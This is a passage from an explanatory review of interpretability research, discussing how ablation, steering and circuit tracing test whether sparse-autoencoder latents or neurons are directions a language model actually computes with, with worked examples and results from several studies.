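For something that varies smoothly around a circle, such as the time of day, there is no single correct number of latents. Nelson and colleagues describe SAEs as covering curved shapes with flat patches. If the latents are evenly spaced and one is active at a time, the squared error is at most 0.067 with 12 latents and 0.017 with 24. A larger SAE can therefore keep lowering its error by splitting the circle into smaller pieces. Two runs with 12 latents could also place them at different points around the circle and rebuild the activations equally well without sharing a single direction.

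## Does the network itself compute with these directions?

A direction can track a property of the input perfectly and still play no part in what the network does. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and both output 1 for a picture of a cat and 0 for anything else. The next layer has a single neuron, which takes input only from the first of the two. The direction (0, 1) responds only to cats, so people will find it coherent, and a method may return it in every run, but removing it would not change the network's output.

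Networks carry information they don't use. The residual stream passes on earlier outputs whether or not later layers use them, and Heap and colleagues found that transformers with random weights preserved much of the structure in their inputs. To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and see what else changes.

### Removing a direction or pushing along it

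Ablation removes a direction from the activations, and steering pushes the activations along it. In the cat example, a cat produces (1, 1) and the next layer's reading is 1. Here is what the two tests give for three directions, all of which respond only to cats:

| Direction | Reading for a cat after ablation | Change in reading after a push of length 5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
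| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.16 | 3 |

Both tests correctly show that the network does not use (0, 1). But (0.6, 0.8) looks important on both because it overlaps with (1, 0), even though the next layer reads only the first neuron. A positive result therefore shows only that a direction overlaps with something the network uses, not that the network uses the direction itself.

Removing a direction can also have no effect even when the network computes with it. If a later neuron fires whenever either of two directions is active, it will still fire after one is removed, as long as the other is active.

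Ablation also usually makes a network work less well, whatever the removed parts did. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, correct for this by comparing it with the removal of a random set of parts of the same size and type. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly when intact, 70% after the random removal and 30% after removal of the parts under study, they score how necessary those parts are as (70 − 30) / 80 = 0.5.

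The value that replaces the removed activation matters too. If a neuron outputs about 5 on every input, later layers will have adjusted to that 5, and setting it to zero disrupts their computation even if the neuron carries no information. Mean ablation avoids this by substituting the neuron's average output. Li and Subramani ran their main experiments with zeros, repeated them with averages, and reached the same conclusions.

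### Why a strong push proves little

In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about 1/48 with any direction that a later layer reads. A push of length 48 along the random direction therefore changes that reading by about 1, as much as a push of length 1 along the direction the layer reads. Each of the thousands of later neurons reads its own direction, so a strong push along almost any direction will change many of their readings.

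Normalisation adds to the problem. Before a transformer layer uses the residual stream vector, it divides the vector by a measure of its size. If the vector has length 10 and we add a push of length 100 at right angles to it, the total length becomes about 100.5, so the division leaves the original contents at about a tenth of the strength they would have had without the push.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering and concept detection, that stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every steering method they tested. A change in the output is therefore poor evidence by itself that the network computes with a direction. A specific change, such as fluent writing about baseball, is much better evidence, because a push in a random direction may garble the text but will rarely have that effect. The best control is a random push of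 the same length, which AxBench's main comparison doesn't include.

### Tracing a circuit

Circuit tracing looks for all the units that matter for some behaviour, instead of testing one direction at a time. The units can be neurons, SAE latents or larger parts of the model. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used it to test whether latents really give smaller circuits than neurons. (This is a different Arora from the one behind the study of word senses.)

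Their main task is subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should predict "have" rather than "has". The benchmark has four sentence templates, ranging from simple subjects to ones with a relative clause, such as "The athlete that the managers like". Each sentence is paired with one whose subject differs in number, so the correct verb form changes. For each template, the researchers used 300 pairs to find the circuit and 40 others to test it. They measured behaviour as the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

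To choose the units, they gave each one a score:

(output on the original sentence − output on its partner) × (change in the logit difference per unit of output)

If a neuron outputs 3 for the plural subject and 1 for the singular one, and each increase of 1 in its output raises the logit difference by 0.5, the neuron's score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. The circuit consists of the units with the highest average scores.

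The second factor is a gradient, which can change a lot as the neuron's output changes. The usual remedy is integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between the two outputs. This study used ten points, and each needs its own backward pass through the model. Arora and colleagues also used RelP, which needs only one backward pass. It treats several nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers, including the normalisation, the attention pattern and the curved part of each neuron's gate.

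RelP needs a correction because a neuron in this model multiplies two values. Suppose the values are 3 and 2, so the output is 6. Multiplying each value by its gradient gives a contribution of 3 × 2 = 6 for the first and 2 × 3 = 6 for the second, which makes 12. RelP halves the gradient so that the contributions add up to 6.

### About 200 neurons for a verb

To test a circuit, the researchers replace every unit outside it with its average output and calculate what they call faithfulness. Unlike the usual measure for decompositions, it is the share of the behaviour that the circuit preserves:

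(logit difference with only the circuit intact − logit difference with every unit ablated) / (logit difference in the full model − logit difference with every unit ablated)

For example, if the full model's logit difference is 5, the fully ablated model's is 1, and the circuit's is 4.6, the faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. They also ablate the circuit and leave everything else intact. The same formula then gives the completeness, which should be close to 0 because nothing outside the circuit should be able to perform the task.

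With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect scores on both measures in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons. A neuron is counted separately at each position in the sentence, so the number of different neurons may be smaller. With integrated gradients, SAE latents gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did, but RelP closed that gap. Arora and colleagues conclude that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents for this purpose.

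The result also held when the method was given only the original sentences, without their partners. In two Gemma 2 models, circuits of neurons were close in size to circuits of latents, and using a wider SAE made little difference.

An SAE doesn't rebuild activations perfectly, and the researchers allowed a circuit of latents to include this error as a single unit. That unit can carry a lot of information, so counting it as one may make the SAEs look better than they are. The test also ablates only the kind of unit being studied. When those units are MLP neurons, attention keeps running as normal, so 200 neurons don't fully explain how the model chooses a verb.

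### Activations and outputs

Earlier studies found "neurons" much worse than SAE latents. Arora and colleagues attribute much of this gap to what those studies counted as neurons. The studies used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, each of which is a weighted sum of the activations of the layer's neurons. On the agreement task, circuits made of actual neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of these output coordinates.

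Suppose a neuron has output weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and an activation of 2, so it adds (1, 1, 1, 1) to the layer's output. A circuit made of neurons can preserve this effect with one unit, while a circuit made of output coordinates needs all four. Keeping only one coordinate preserves a quarter of the effect along the neuron's own direction. The difference can be much larger in real models, whose output vectors have thousands of coordinates.

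DUNE's transformer baseline has the same weakness because it consists of MLP outputs, which lack the special status of neurons. In the agreement task, the highest-scoring output coordinates were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

### From Dallas to Austin

The agreement task is very simple, so Arora and colleagues also traced questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of the same model. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier used cross-layer transcoders to trace this question in another model, and found separate groups of latents for the steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

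The new method selected 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched the earlier ones, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. The interventions changed the model's top answer for every group except "state".

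They also varied a single "say a capital" neuron across 50 such questions. In most of them, this alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". A change this specific is hard to explain as general damage, even though some of the multipliers may push neurons well outside their normal range.

This account leaves out the other 234 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they call for better ways to group neurons and describe them automatically. The number of connections is an even bigger problem. On the agreement task, a circuit needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8.

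A neuron can be useful in a circuit without having a single meaning. One of the most important neurons for choosing the verb after "The secretaries near the cars" has negative outputs on plural subjects in English. Its positive outputs seem to occur on Spanish and Portuguese forms of "to be able to", though this pattern is less clean. Ablation shows that the neuron helps choose the verb, but not whether splitting the neuron would make its role clearer.

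By contrast, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, build circuits from SAE latents. They argue that circuits of raw neurons are dense and hard to read because neurons are polysemantic. Their method predicts each latent's activation from those of earlier latents without intervening on the model, and uses a penalty to keep the number of connections small. This takes much less compute than intervening, but it can link two latents that merely respond to the same word. Yin and colleagues don't claim to recover the causal effect of each connection.

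### Does one task have one circuit?

A circuit that works for one sentence template may not describe a broader ability. Li and Subramani tested this in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, multiple-choice science questions and working out who receives an object in a story. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

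Consistency here is the share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. The median was about 4% when the units were neurons. When the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, it was 89% with integrated gradients.

The specificity test compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of neurons, removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points more. For circuits made of heads and blocks, the difference was less than one point, because different tasks share most of the same large parts. Neuron circuits are therefore specific to their tasks, though they vary greatly from example to example.

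SAE latents might have had both properties if they matched the network's own features. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE on the residual stream after every layer:

| Average over six tasks | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Extra damage from removing the task's own circuit, as a share of original accuracy | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Units in the task's circuit | 2,242 | 226 |

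The latents were as specific as the neurons and only somewhat more consistent. Most of the difference came from addition, where consistency was 4% with neurons and 41% with latents. SAEs with four times as many latents did no better on the three tasks the researchers checked.

The way the procedure chooses its starting circuits could account for the whole apparent advantage of SAEs in the last row, where removing 226 latents did about as much damage as removing 2,242 neurons. For each example, the procedure starts with 10% of all 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000. For latents, it starts with 10% of only those whose activation differs between the original input and its altered partner, or about 1,100 to 3,100. The starting circuits are therefore 8 to 22 times smaller for latents. A fairer test would remove equal numbers of neurons and latents and compare the damage.

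The SAEs also left out 6–53% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer. Li and Subramani kept this missing part fixed when they removed latents, so it could still carry information that the removed latents had represented.

In the task about who receives an object, removing the 256 latents shared by at least half of the examples left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top latents made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while those that identify the correct name differ from example to example. This may explain why so few units recur.

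The low consistency is compatible with the 200-neuron result for verb agreement. Arora and colleagues averaged scores over sentences built from the same template, which favours neurons that matter in all of them. A circuit containing a tenth of a model's neurons must include thousands that matter very little for a given example, and these could easily vary by chance. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even in smaller circuits, neurons were far less consistent than heads and blocks.

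The answer also depends on the attribution method. Li and Subramani compared the circuits of neurons that RelP and a form of integrated gradients found for the same task. On average, only 16% of the neurons that appeared in at least one of the two circuits appeared in both. A claim that the model computes something with certain units should therefore name the method that found them.

### Simple baselines

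If SAE latents are the directions that a model computes with, they should be useful for detecting concepts and controlling the model. Wu and colleagues tested both uses on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. They took the concepts from the published labels of SAE latents and had a language model write examples of each.

The detection test measured how often a passage with the concept scored higher than one without it, where guessing gives 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each output three separate ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

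| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights (LoRA) | Not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both tasks (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

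On both tasks, the SAE latents did worse than difference-in-means, which only subtracts one average from another. A classifier that counted words scored 0.914 on detection, almost the same as the better choice of latent. Arora and colleagues cite this study and one by Kantamneni and others to support the point that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries.

In the last two rows, detection rises from 0.695 to 0.917 when latents are chosen by how well they separate the training examples instead of by their published labels. Those labels were generated automatically and often describe individual tokens rather than broader ideas. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor results are at least partly due to the labels.

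However, choosing latents that detect better didn't improve steering, and the probe was excellent at detection but worse than the latents at steering. We should expect this mismatch, because the best weights for reading a feature can differ from the direction that the feature adds. In the earlier example with a cat at (1, 0) and a car at (0.6, 0.8), the weights (1, −0.75) read the cat's strength exactly, but adding (1, −0.75) to the activations adds 1.56 cats and subtracts 0.94 cars.

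### A reply on steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench made SAEs look worse than they are. They labelled latents in Gemma-2-9B using posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic, such as "baseball". A latent got a tag if it was active in posts with that tag and mostly inactive in others. They discarded rare tags and latents that scored poorly on a quick estimate of their effect on the output, then kept up to 50 of the best matches per site.

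Steering with topics from several of the sites scored close to the roughly 0.6 that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA on this model. Their SAE latents had scored below 0.2, and prompting still did better than steering. Performance fell only modestly when the researchers left out the estimate of each latent's effect on the output. So latents often had the matching effect even if they were chosen only for when they activate, which is encouraging.

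The two scores in the comparison with LoRA aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of concepts. Prompting also scored higher than it had in AxBench, possibly because "baseball" is simpler than many of the SAE labels. The test used 50 of the best matches from an SAE with about 131,000 latents, so it can show what some latents are capable of, but not what a typical one does.

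Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" and think this makes it less useful in production. They think it is mainly useful in research, for checking whether a label describes what a latent does or only reflects a quirk of the dataset that suggested the label.

SAEs have done better on some tasks. Wu and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others in which SAEs gave the best tradeoff for stopping a model from writing regular expressions in its code. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues used SAEs to erase concepts, further training restored less of the lost knowledge than it did after erasure with RMU. SAEs also don't require a list of concepts in advance, whereas every supervised method in AxBench used one, which came from SAE latents.

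### Why neither winning nor losing settles the matter

A supervised method can detect a concept better than a correct direction does because it is designed for detection, not for finding the network's own features. Suppose a network has separate features for football, tennis and golf, and an SAE finds all three. If each latent is tested as a detector of "sport", it will catch only a third of the examples. Difference-in-means combines the three directions into one and will probably detect sport much better, even if the network never uses that combination. The latents' lower scores are therefore only weak evidence about whether football, tennis and golf are real features.

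The fact that prompting outperformed these directions in AxBench is even weaker evidence about whether the network computes with them, because a prompt isn't a direction and the models had been trained to follow instructions. The result matters a great deal for controlling a model, but it doesn't show which directions the model uses when it processes the prompt.

Success at steering is equally ambiguous evidence that the network computes with a direction. ReFT-r1 learns its direction partly by making the desired responses more likely, so it may find one that controls the model well but hardly ever occurs in normal use. In an extreme case, adding a large multiple of the vocabulary vector for "golf" in the last layer will make the model say "golf" even if no earlier layer has ever produced anything along that direction. Some of the steering with groups of neurons and the vocabulary tests of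 ROTATE's channels had a milder form of this problem.

Stronger evidence would combine tests that fail in different ways. The direction should be active on ordinary inputs that have the property. Removing it at its natural strength should harm the behaviour that depends on the property more than removing a random part of equal size, and leave other behaviour mostly intact. Later layers should also have weights that use the direction, as Olah and colleagues showed for curve detectors in InceptionV1. In the cat example, (0.6, 0.8) would pass most of these tests, and only the next layer's weights show that the network uses (1, 0) instead.
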